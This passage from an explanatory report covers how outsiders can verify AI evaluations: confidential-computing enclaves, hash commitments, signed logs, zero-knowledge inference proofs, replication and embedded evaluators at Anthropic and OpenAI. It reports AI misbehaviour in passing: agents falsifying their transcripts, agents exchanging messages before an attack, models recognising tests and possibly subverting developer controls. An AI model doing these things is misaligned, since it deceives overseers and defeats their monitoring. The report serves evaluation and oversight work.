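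*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends hardware enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which manufacturer to trust. This makes the audit score more credible, but a weakness in any one of the systems could expose both the model weights and the test questions.

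### What the protection costs in speed

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of their system at less than 5%, citing Nvidia, which makes the GPUs. Independent measurements from 2026 are mostly higher. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested two open-weight models on one H100 GPU, and *EnclaveX* (2026) tested the newer H200. The GLM-5.1 figures come from Pour Demain's tests on Tinfoil's platform.

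| Test | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B on one H100 | About 21% more delay and 18% fewer tokens per second |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B on one H100 | 27–30% more delay and 21% fewer tokens per second |
| *EnclaveX* on one H200 | 35–63% overhead in tokens per second |
| GLM-5.1 on eight H200s, ordinary use | 6.7% overhead |
| GLM-5.1 on eight H200s, reading activations | 33.4% overhead |

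The GPU itself computes at nearly full speed. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data that passes between the GPU and the CPU. Larger batches of requests reduce the overhead because the GPU does more work for each exchange. An evaluator running thousands of test questions can often use large batches.

Reading activations increases the overhead because vllm-lens has to turn off a shortcut that lets the GPU replay a recorded series of instructions. The CPU then sends the instructions one at a time, and encryption slows each exchange.

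The evaluator would have to wait longer than the overhead figures suggest. In another set of timings from McCann-Sayles and Verma, a task took 0.445 seconds in ordinary use, 1.567 seconds with vllm-lens and 2.168 seconds with vllm-lens in confidential mode. Confidential mode added 38% to the vllm-lens time, but the two together took almost five times as long as ordinary use. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a better design could reduce this slowdown by leaving the shortcut on for layers that nobody is studying.

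An evaluator with a week to test a model could accept its ordinary questions taking 30% longer, but would have to choose more carefully which questions to run with the activations recorded.

### Google's pilot and current use

In August 2026, Google announced the first use of an enclave to test a developer's proprietary model on another organisation's private questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a Gemini Flash Lite model with two evaluators. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, used questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tried to get the model to produce harmful content relevant to Singapore.

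The pilot is much better evidence than the GPT-2 trial because both sides had real secrets. But the evaluators tested the model's outputs, so the pilot shows how to keep questions private during black-box testing and leaves open whether Google would let outsiders examine a model's activations.

Isaac and colleagues state that Google cannot see the evaluators' prompts. This is hard to accept if Google itself is under suspicion, given the limitations that Trask and colleagues list. Google developed the model, owned the servers, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system but could not rebuild an identical copy. Google also ran the model with proprietary code that AVERI could not fully inspect. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

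Google would still have had to cheat deliberately to get the questions. The pilot therefore offers good protection against questions accidentally entering training data, which may well be the more common problem. An evaluator that wanted stronger protection could ask to run the test on another company's cloud, but Google would then have to trust a competitor with its weights.

The published details also reveal a small secret of a kind that export limits don't protect. Google loaded the uncompressed weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite onto a server with one 80-gigabyte GPU, so a competitor can infer that the weights probably take up less than 80 gigabytes.

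The technology also protects customers. Apple and Google already run AI services on protected hardware to keep users' data private, though *OpenPcc* (2026) points out that others can't use their closed systems. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles for such a service. The FAR.AI report notes that Anthropic has committed to a prototype that would sign a model's outputs to show which weights produced them.

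No frontier developer appears to give outside evaluators routine access to internals through an enclave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have put in place. Trask and colleagues attribute the gap more to legal agreements and code review than to computing costs. In their pilot, rewriting Google's software so that AVERI could check all of it would have been too much work.

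Memory is a further problem for the largest models. Eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes in total, enough for GLM-5.1 but too little for a model of two terabytes or more. According to the FAR.AI report, current confidential computing is generally impractical for models that large. As a next step, Trask and colleagues plan to spread a model across many protected servers linked by encrypted connections.

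## Checking results when the evaluator or developer may be compromised

Protected hardware can keep a developer and an evaluator from reading each other's secrets, but it gives less assurance to an outsider who trusts neither and sees only the published score. Either organisation could lie, and an intruder could alter an honest organisation's records. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. However, some of the techniques such an audit would need are decades old and cost almost nothing.

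### Five things a sceptic would check

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model answered 120 of 300 private questions correctly, or 40%. A sceptic would want to know:

- whether the evaluator fixed the questions and the answer key before testing
- whether the model that the developer released is the one that gave the answers
- whether the transcripts record what happened
- whether 120 answers really match the key
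- whether anybody left out other runs

Scoring is the easiest part to check, because anyone with the model's answers, the answer key and the scorer can rescore the test. Omitted runs are the hardest to check for, because a sceptic needs evidence that there were no unreported runs.

### Fixing the test in advance

A commitment is a short published fingerprint that fixes a hidden file, so that nobody can later change the file unnoticed. Before testing, the evaluator puts the questions, the answer key and the scorer into one file and publishes

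c = H(test file ‖ random value)

Here ‖ means joining two things end to end, and H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 32-byte fingerprint. After the test, the evaluator reveals the file and the random value so that anyone can recalculate c.

To cheat, the evaluator would need two different files with the same fingerprint. With known methods, finding such a pair for SHA-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. At a billion billion attempts a second, this would take around ten trillion years.

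The random value stops people from guessing the hidden file. Suppose the developer has already seen ten multiple-choice questions through its API, and the evaluator commits only to the answer key. With four options per question, there are 4¹⁰ possible keys, or about a million. The developer could hash them all within seconds and see which one gives c. If the evaluator adds 32 random bytes before hashing, the developer has to guess those as well, which is infeasible.

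Once the evaluator reveals the whole file, it can no longer be used as a private test. To reveal only some of the questions, the evaluator can calculate a separate fingerprint for each question, hash the fingerprints together in pairs, and repeat until only one is left to publish. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To reveal one question out of 300, the evaluator supplies it with at most nine other fingerprints (288 bytes), which is enough to recalculate the published one. Someone other than the evaluator has to choose which questions to reveal. If the evaluator had swapped 30 of the 300 questions after publishing the final fingerprint, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time.

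The developer can commit to the model's weights in the same way. Each side should publish its fingerprint before it receives anything from the other, so the developer can't tune the model to the questions and the evaluator can't pick questions after seeing how the model does.

South, Camuto and colleagues suggest in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) that a company could use the fingerprint of a secret test to show that two of its models were given the same test. They concede that a score is uninformative if nobody else knows anything about the test, and propose separate proofs of facts about the questions.

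A commitment doesn't stop an earlier leak. If Epoch AI had committed to FrontierMath before OpenAI tested o3, the fingerprint would have matched afterwards, even though OpenAI already had most of the problems. An evaluator could also commit to 20 different tests and reveal only the one whose result it likes. Each commitment should name the evaluation it belongs to, and readers should treat any commitment the evaluator never opens as a missing result.

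### Linking and signing the records

Transcripts don't exist until the test is under way, so the evaluator can't commit to them in advance. Instead, the logging software can give each new entry a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

A toy version of H shows the effect. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the record, and keeps the last two digits. The starting fingerprint is 10, and a model passes 12, 9 and 14 tasks in three runs. Somebody later changes the 9 to 19.

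| Entry | Original record | Original fingerprint | Altered record | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 passes | 82 | 12 passes | 82 |
| 2 | 9 passes | 83 | 19 passes | 93 |
| 3 | 14 passes | 95 | 14 passes | 65 |

The change affects every later fingerprint, so anyone who knows that the last one should be 95 can tell that the log was altered. With this toy function, a forger could hide the change by also changing the third record to 44, which brings the last fingerprint back to 95. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a second change for SHA-256.

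A forger who can rewrite the whole log doesn't need a repair, because the new fingerprints (82, 93 and 65) are consistent with each other. Signatures make this harder. A separate machine signs each fingerprint with a secret key that the forger doesn't have, so the forger can calculate the 93 but can't sign it. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key.

The signing machine must be out of the model's reach, and it must observe events itself. Signing the transcripts that OpenAI's agents falsified in July would have certified the false entries. It is safer if the software that carries out the model's commands runs outside the sandbox and the result is signed there before the model can alter it.

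Who holds the signing key also matters, because a developer that holds it can sign a false log. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party whose cheating the reader wants to detect.

Signatures don't reveal that records have been deleted from the end of a log. If somebody removes the third record, the remaining fingerprints, 82 and 83, still match their records and have valid signatures, so the log looks exactly like that of a test with two runs.

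To keep anyone from secretly deleting the newest records, the signing machine can send its latest fingerprint to somebody else or to a public log. If that fingerprint is for record 95 but the evaluator's log stops at record 83, a reader can tell that records are missing. If the machine publishes a fingerprint every hour, a forger can remove at most the last hour of records unnoticed. The published fingerprints also protect older records if somebody steals the signing key.

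Similar public logs already exist for protected hardware. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes logs that keep the hardware's certificates and changes to its code, so an auditor can later check what ran on a given day. An evaluator would need to add only 32 bytes an hour. METR treats even the timing of a test as sensitive, so an evaluator like METR would have to publish on a fixed schedule, whether or not it was testing anything.

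### Accounting for every run

A linked log can show that nobody has removed a run from it, but it can't rule out test runs made with logging switched off.

The developer's server records can be compared with the evaluator's log to find runs missing from the log. Suppose the log contains one run of 300 questions, with one request per question, but the developer served 8,100 requests from the evaluator's key. That is enough for 27 runs, so 26 are unexplained. To hide them, somebody would have to falsify both organisations' records. The log should record the start of each run, before anyone knows the result, so that the evaluator can't later dismiss a bad run as one that never properly began.

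This comparison doesn't help with runs the developer makes privately, because the developer controls the servers. Fresh questions help if the evaluator sends them only after the developer has committed to the weights. The developer then can't have tried 27 variants on those questions and submitted the best, though it could still have practised on similar ones.

An evaluator may also have honest reasons to drop a run, such as a server failure. It can list those reasons in the committed file, along with the number of runs and how it will combine their results. AISI already preregisters its evaluations, so committing to these rules would take little extra work.

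### Proving a score without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a weights file produced the answers, which the file's fingerprint alone can't. Such a proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true. Here the secret is the weights, and the statement is that weights with a certain fingerprint gave these answers to these questions.

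South and colleagues describe the procedure roughly as follows:

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights and translates the model's calculations into a long list of equations.
2. It runs the model on the questions as usual.
3. For each answer, it produces a proof that weights with the published fingerprint satisfy all the equations.
4. It bundles the proofs, or combines them into a single proof that 120 of the 300 answers are correct. The single proof costs more but keeps the individual answers private.
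5. Anyone can check the result without the weights.

After the model's release, a user can challenge the developer to prove that a particular answer came from weights with the same fingerprint as the evaluated ones. This would link the evaluation score to the released product, and could catch a swap like the one involving Llama 4 Maverick without relying on differences in writing style.

A proof would be of little use if checking it took as long as running the model, but random checks can expose a wrong calculation with little computation. Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. For example, if matrix W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix X has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product WX has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a dishonest developer claims that the last number is 51.

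The checker picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3. Multiplying X by them gives (28, 38), and multiplying W by the result gives (104, 236). Multiplying the claimed product by the same two numbers gives (104, 239), so the claimed product is wrong. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the standard method takes a trillion steps, while this check takes about 300 million.

The developer must not know the random numbers in advance, or it could choose an error that the check would miss. In practice, the developer derives them from a hash of everything it has already committed to, so it can't predict them and nobody has to send them. Modern proof systems apply more elaborate checks of the same general kind to committed numbers that the checker never sees, and add random masking so that the developer's replies reveal nothing.

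### From 250,000 weights to 400 billion

South and colleagues tested the procedure on eight small models. For a classifier with 3,600 weights, generating a proof took 0.3 seconds. For nanoGPT, a tiny language model with 250,000 weights, it took about 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte key file. Checking the proof took less than three seconds. Each proof covered only one token, so proving 300 one-token answers in sequence would have taken almost ten days.

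Other researchers soon proved the outputs of much larger models. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues proved the output of GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. According to *DiFR*, one system took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. Another took 803 seconds for one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, after 986 seconds of preparation.

Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which has proved outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion weights that uses about 16 billion of them for each token. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU.

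| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400.7 billion weights | About 32 billion weights |
| Cost compared with running the model | 71–93 times | 41–50 times |
| Length of text | 1,024 tokens | Up to 16,384 tokens |
| What the standard proof checks | One token | The whole reply, including where it stops |
| Size of the proof | About 19 megabytes | 106–477 mebibytes |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

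The two overhead figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's own figure for FlashProve, which Song cites, compares the proving time per GPU with the time an eight-GPU server takes to process the prompt. Solberg compares Sable with its own software for running the model.

Sable makes proving a whole test fairly cheap. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so a test with 300 answers of that length would cost about $19 and take just under eight hours on one GPU. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs, or about 63 such tests, would reveal all of a closed model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends the current system for auditors of open-weight models.

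FlashProve avoids this problem, but its standard proof suits multiple-choice questions better than long answers. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but to a looser standard. According to Solberg, FlashProve also accepts a truncated reply as valid. A developer could exploit this on a test of dangerous knowledge by cutting off an answer before the dangerous part.

### Proofs about a slightly different model

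Sable and FlashProve both prove the output of a modified model. A proof needs exact arithmetic, but ordinary AI software rounds numbers as it calculates, and its results can depend on the order of the calculations and on how many requests the server handles at once. Both systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers first.

The conversion changes the model's behaviour. On a standard sample of text, the most likely next token differed between the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B and the original in 13.7% of positions. For FlashProve, it differed in 7–9% of positions. The effect on scores seems to be smaller. Solberg found that the whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored 1.4 and 1.6 points lower than the originals on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

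A difference of that size wouldn't matter much for a score of 40% with a standard error of 2.8 points. It matters more for what the proof shows, because a developer that proves a score for the whole-number version and sells the original has again tested one model and released another. The developer can avoid this by selling the whole-number version. In Solberg's tests, that version generated text as fast as a common 8-bit version when handling one request at a time, and at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed when handling 32 at once.

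Song proposes to prove the ordinary calculations instead, within a permitted rounding error. To reduce the computation needed, the proof covers only a random sample of the work. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, k random samples include at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. Ten samples therefore catch the cheating 99.9% of the time if half the work is wrong, but less than 10% of the time if 1% is wrong.

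Song's standard setting guarantees detection only if at least half of the computation or half of the tokens are wrong. It uses 315 samples. It needs that many because a dishonest provider could privately retry the proof until the samples missed the errors. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 2,073 samples. The largest model for which Song reports a full proving time has 0.6 billion weights, and the proof took 450 seconds.

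*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that takes even less computation. The server commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, then reveals the values along one random path through the model. For a model with 7 billion weights, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12 milliseconds, while an older full proof took 388 seconds to produce. The server must also reveal the weights along the path, so the developer of a closed model would probably not want to answer many of these checks.

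Sampling works well for catching a developer that runs a cheaper model throughout, but much less well for catching one that changes a single dangerous answer among 300.

### What an inference proof leaves out

An inference proof establishes how a model responded to its input, but in a test of an agent, much of that input comes from outside the model. Song lists the truth of results from external tools among the things the method doesn't cover. A developer could prove that its model produced certain commands after seeing certain outputs, even if somebody had made up those outputs. An evaluator would still need signed records from the sandbox.

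Agents also produce far more text than these systems can handle. Sable's longest proof covers 16,384 tokens, while many of the transcripts from the July incident at OpenAI were millions of tokens long. The computation needed for a proof grows faster than the length of the text, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a valid proof ties an answer to the committed weights but doesn't establish that the model is as large as the developer says. This shouldn't affect a test score, which applies to the committed weights whatever their size, but it would affect a rule that covered only models above a certain size.

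The developer also needs the evaluator's questions to produce a zero-knowledge proof. The proof protects the developer's weights from the sceptic, but not the questions from the developer. An evaluator that needs both the weights and the questions kept secret still has to use protected hardware, or accept that the questions are no longer private.

### Repeating the test elsewhere

If several evaluators test the same model, a false result from one of them stands out. Suppose there are three, and each has a 5% chance of being compromised. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three are compromised is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. If readers accept whatever two of the three agree on, an attacker needs only two, and the chance that at least two are compromised is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%.

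Now suppose that all three use software from the same vendor, which also has a 5% chance of being compromised, and that whoever compromises the vendor can change all three results. The chance that all three fail becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.000125, or about 5.01%. Adding a hundred more evaluators with the same vendor wouldn't bring the chance below 5%.

If three evaluators use the same software, switching one of them to another vendor's product cuts the chance that all three fail together by a factor of about 19, to about 0.26%. That is the roughly 5.2% chance that the two still sharing a vendor fail together, multiplied by the 5% chance that the third fails. An evaluator choosing between two equally good products should probably pick the one that others don't use.

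Evaluators sometimes share suppliers, as the incidents in Irregular's test environments showed. They may also share dependencies that are harder to spot than a vendor named in a contract, such as an open-source package, a model that grades answers or a cloud provider.

The three evaluators also get the model from the same developer. If the developer gives them all the same special version, their results will agree but be misleading. Evaluators can avoid this only with an open-weight model, which they can run themselves.

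Agreement between scores is also a fairly imprecise check. Two honest evaluators using different sets of 300 equally hard questions could easily get 37% and 43%. If the true score were 40%, 95% of such pairs would fall within about 8 points of each other, so a forger who added 5 points would usually escape notice. Using the same questions makes the comparison more precise but exposes the questions to three organisations. If each organisation has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 14%.

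*VeriLLM* (2025), which concerns networks of independent computers that run AI models, warns that checking results by repeating them takes a lot of computation and fails when checkers skip the work. An evaluator could, for example, copy the first published score. To prevent this, each evaluator can commit to its score before any of them reveals one, by publishing a hash of the score combined with a secret random value. Without the random value, anyone could work out the score on a 300-question test by hashing all 301 possible scores.

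Repeating a calculation takes less computation if the second party has the weights. With *TOPLOC*, the server stores a compact summary of the model's internal values, which the checker can verify much faster than the model produced the text. The summary takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 33 kilobytes for an answer of 4,096 tokens. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. Checking a closed model this way would require giving someone outside the developer a copy of the weights, which few developers would allow.

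### Dividing custody

Organisations can also split control of a secret or a task so that none of them can misuse it alone. For a secret, they can use a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key to an encrypted file of test questions is the number 7. The evaluator draws the line y = 7 + 5x and gives three organisations one point each: (1, 12), (2, 17) and (3, 22). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key where it crosses x = 0. One organisation alone can't, because a line through a single point can cross x = 0 at any value. Real systems choose the slope at random and use arithmetic with remainders, so that a single point gives no information about the key.

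With the same 5% risk of theft at each organisation, a thief can get the key about 0.7% of the time if two of the three points are needed, compared with 5% if one organisation holds it. Requiring all three points would reduce the risk of theft to 0.0125%, but losing any one of them would make the private test unusable because nobody could open it. If each organisation also has a 5% chance of losing its point, the chance of a lockout would be about 14%. Requiring two of three therefore seems better for most tests.

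These figures again assume that break-ins are independent. If all three organisations keep their points with the same cloud company, one break-in there may be enough to expose the file. The protection also ends when two organisations combine their points to run the test, because the whole file then exists on one machine.

Another option is for three evaluators to each write 100 questions and keep them from the other two. If one set leaks and a model that would otherwise score 40% answers it perfectly, the overall score rises by 20 points, compared with 60 if all 300 questions had leaked. The leak would also be obvious, because the model would score 100% on one set and about 40% on the other two.

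The work can also be divided among organisations. One might run the test, a second sign the records and a third mark the answers. The first then can't alter a signed transcript, and the third can't change a score without risking exposure when someone re-marks the answers. But waiting for another organisation to approve a step could use up much of the short time that evaluators get with a model.

### Choosing between the methods

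None of these methods shows that a test measures the right thing. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proven result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A commitment to the original version of FrontierMath would have proved that nobody had changed its answer key, and a zero-knowledge proof would have confirmed a model's score against that key, even though some of the key's answers were wrong.

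Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a test's construct validity, which is whether it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. To do this, experts have to read the questions, preferably before the evaluator commits to them. If they find a mistake later, the evaluator can still correct it, but should keep the original file and report the score with and without the correction.

Evaluators can use commitments and linked records now with few resources, and doing so would settle many disputes about whether somebody changed a test or its records. Repeating a test takes far more resources, so it makes most sense for results that affect a decision about releasing a model. Zero-knowledge proofs are promising for checking short answers from a model whose identity is in doubt, but they are not yet practical for long tests of agents.

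| Method | What it proves | Whom a sceptic still has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Nobody has changed the file since the evaluator published its fingerprint | Everyone who saw the file before the test | Almost none, but fully opening it ends the test's secrecy |
| Signed, linked records | Nobody has altered or removed entries up to the last published fingerprint | Whoever runs the machine that records and signs events | Little computing, plus a separate machine |
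| Remote attestation | Which software the protected hardware loaded | The chip maker and whoever houses the server | About 7–60% more computing for ordinary questions |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights gave these answers | The test's author and, for agents, whoever supplies the tool results | About 70–90 times the ordinary computing with FlashProve |
| Sampled proof | No large part of the computation was wrong | The developer, for small changes | Less than a full proof, rising with the number of samples |
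| Replication | Several evaluators got similar results | At least one evaluator, their shared suppliers and the developer | The full price of the test each time |
| Divided custody | Nothing about the score, but no single holder can misuse the secret | Enough of the holders not to collude | Coordination and delay |

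## Evaluators working inside companies, and rules for access and disclosure

Commitments, proofs and protected hardware let an outsider check something without seeing the developer's secrets. A developer can also bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for weeks or months, usually on its computers, and see some of what its staff see. This keeps secret material inside the company and lets the evaluators study things that test scores don't cover, such as how the company trains and monitors its models. But the evaluators depend on the company they are judging for almost everything they use.

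In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise on 12 September, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The two companies have since carried out the promise quite differently.

### The case for starting before release

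Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing a finished model isn't enough. A model can do serious harm while only the developer's staff are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

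Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier. The case partly supports this, since an evaluator with access to the training runs could have found the agents' messages to each other two months before the attack. But an OpenAI team noticed some of those messages, and the company still didn't prevent the attack. An embedded evaluator would have helped only by taking the messages more seriously and getting somebody to act.

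Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about a model:

- training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's controls
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour
- the model never attempted it during internal use
- the developer would detect any reasoning about it

The third claim requires a lot of access. Suppose evaluators read 10,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and find no attempts. They can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the company has a million records, the rest could still contain up to about 300 attempts. To establish a lower limit, the evaluators would have to search far more of the records, which is hard from outside the company.

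### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR tried a less intensive approach between 16 February and 16 March 2026, when it assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

METR also wrote private reports, and the companies had to approve what it disclosed from their nonpublic information. METR states in the public report that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can use these notes to see where to be careful, but they have to rely on METR's judgment of what counts as important.

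No law required the four companies to take part or to stay until the end. When participation is voluntary, an evaluator has to consider whether a harsh finding will make a company withdraw. Announcing every withdrawal would make leaving more embarrassing, but the evaluator would still lack the evidence a departing company would have provided.

The terms for an ordinary test were stricter. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without guardrails and the raw reasoning. In return, METR needed OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve its post about the results. A right of approval gives a company more power than a right to redact, because the company can withhold approval until it likes the wording.

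### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic can require redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto publication.

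Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Both get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was an early test of the redaction terms. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

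The reason for the redactions is plausible, because detailed evidence of how AI speeds up research could help a competitor speed up its own. But Anthropic's power to redact mattered more here than its lack of a veto, because readers who can't see most of the best evidence have to rely on METR's judgement. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

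METR had kept the right to disclose that the report had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redactions. It used this right at the top of the report and added a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Without these disclosures, readers might have thought the report was complete.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had reached separate agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings.

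The terms in the table come from Anthropic, Apollo and Transluce, and from OpenAI's announcement as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Evaluator and host | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments of models and safety practices | Employee-like, for six people | METR's own reports, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a test of its monitors is also planned | Versions of the model from that run, training and test records, monitoring records | Independent, with redactions and possible delay |
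| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could subvert controls unnoticed | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff, for six people over four months | Two reports, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts, for six weeks | One report, covering released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

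Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within the selected run, which is valuable, but it can't compare that run with others unless OpenAI widens the scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in the most detail. OpenAI pays for computing but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff, and it must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will also receive the unredacted report.

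Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about it. If that model behaved worse than the released ones, the board committee would find out but the public wouldn't. The publication ban removes one of the main benefits of embedding, since much of Apollo's case for embedding concerns models that the public can't yet use.

Apollo faces a different restriction, which bars it from publishing what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This prevents Apollo from publishing an employee's honest mistake as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over awkward testimony. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

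Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. This argument is weaker for a finding about how a model behaved in training, because such a finding may not help attackers. Any delay should have a fixed end date, since the finding may otherwise be published too late to inform the decision it was meant for.

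Goodfire's role looks more like a contractor's, as Mowshowitz also concludes. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is less independent than the other three assessments.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

OpenAI's programme attracted criticism immediately. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

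In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Chen said discussions were continuing and accused Apollo of trying to influence the decision.

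Both statements could be true, because Chen's word "initial" may mean that OpenAI intends to widen the access later. But four months is a short time, and the four claims Apollo was supposed to assess cover testing and internal use as well as training. Apollo can't tell from part of one training run whether a model misbehaved when OpenAI's staff used it. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, also judged the access insufficient for assessing the claims.

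Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. That right doesn't give Apollo more access, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to claim a thorough outside assessment if one hasn't taken place.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an internal investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It alleged that they had shared confidential information with an outside safety evaluator without following established procedures.

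The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In an open letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

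The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something outside the permitted channel, and a company can enforce a genuine rule selectively. To judge, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, what the rules said at the time and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell evaluators. A company could reduce their fear by stating in writing which subjects they may discuss freely with an embedded evaluator and who decides doubtful cases. OpenAI's November programme has a protocol for conversations with employees. Its rule on formal confirmation governs what Apollo can publish, but employees also need to know what they can safely say.

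### Dependence on the host

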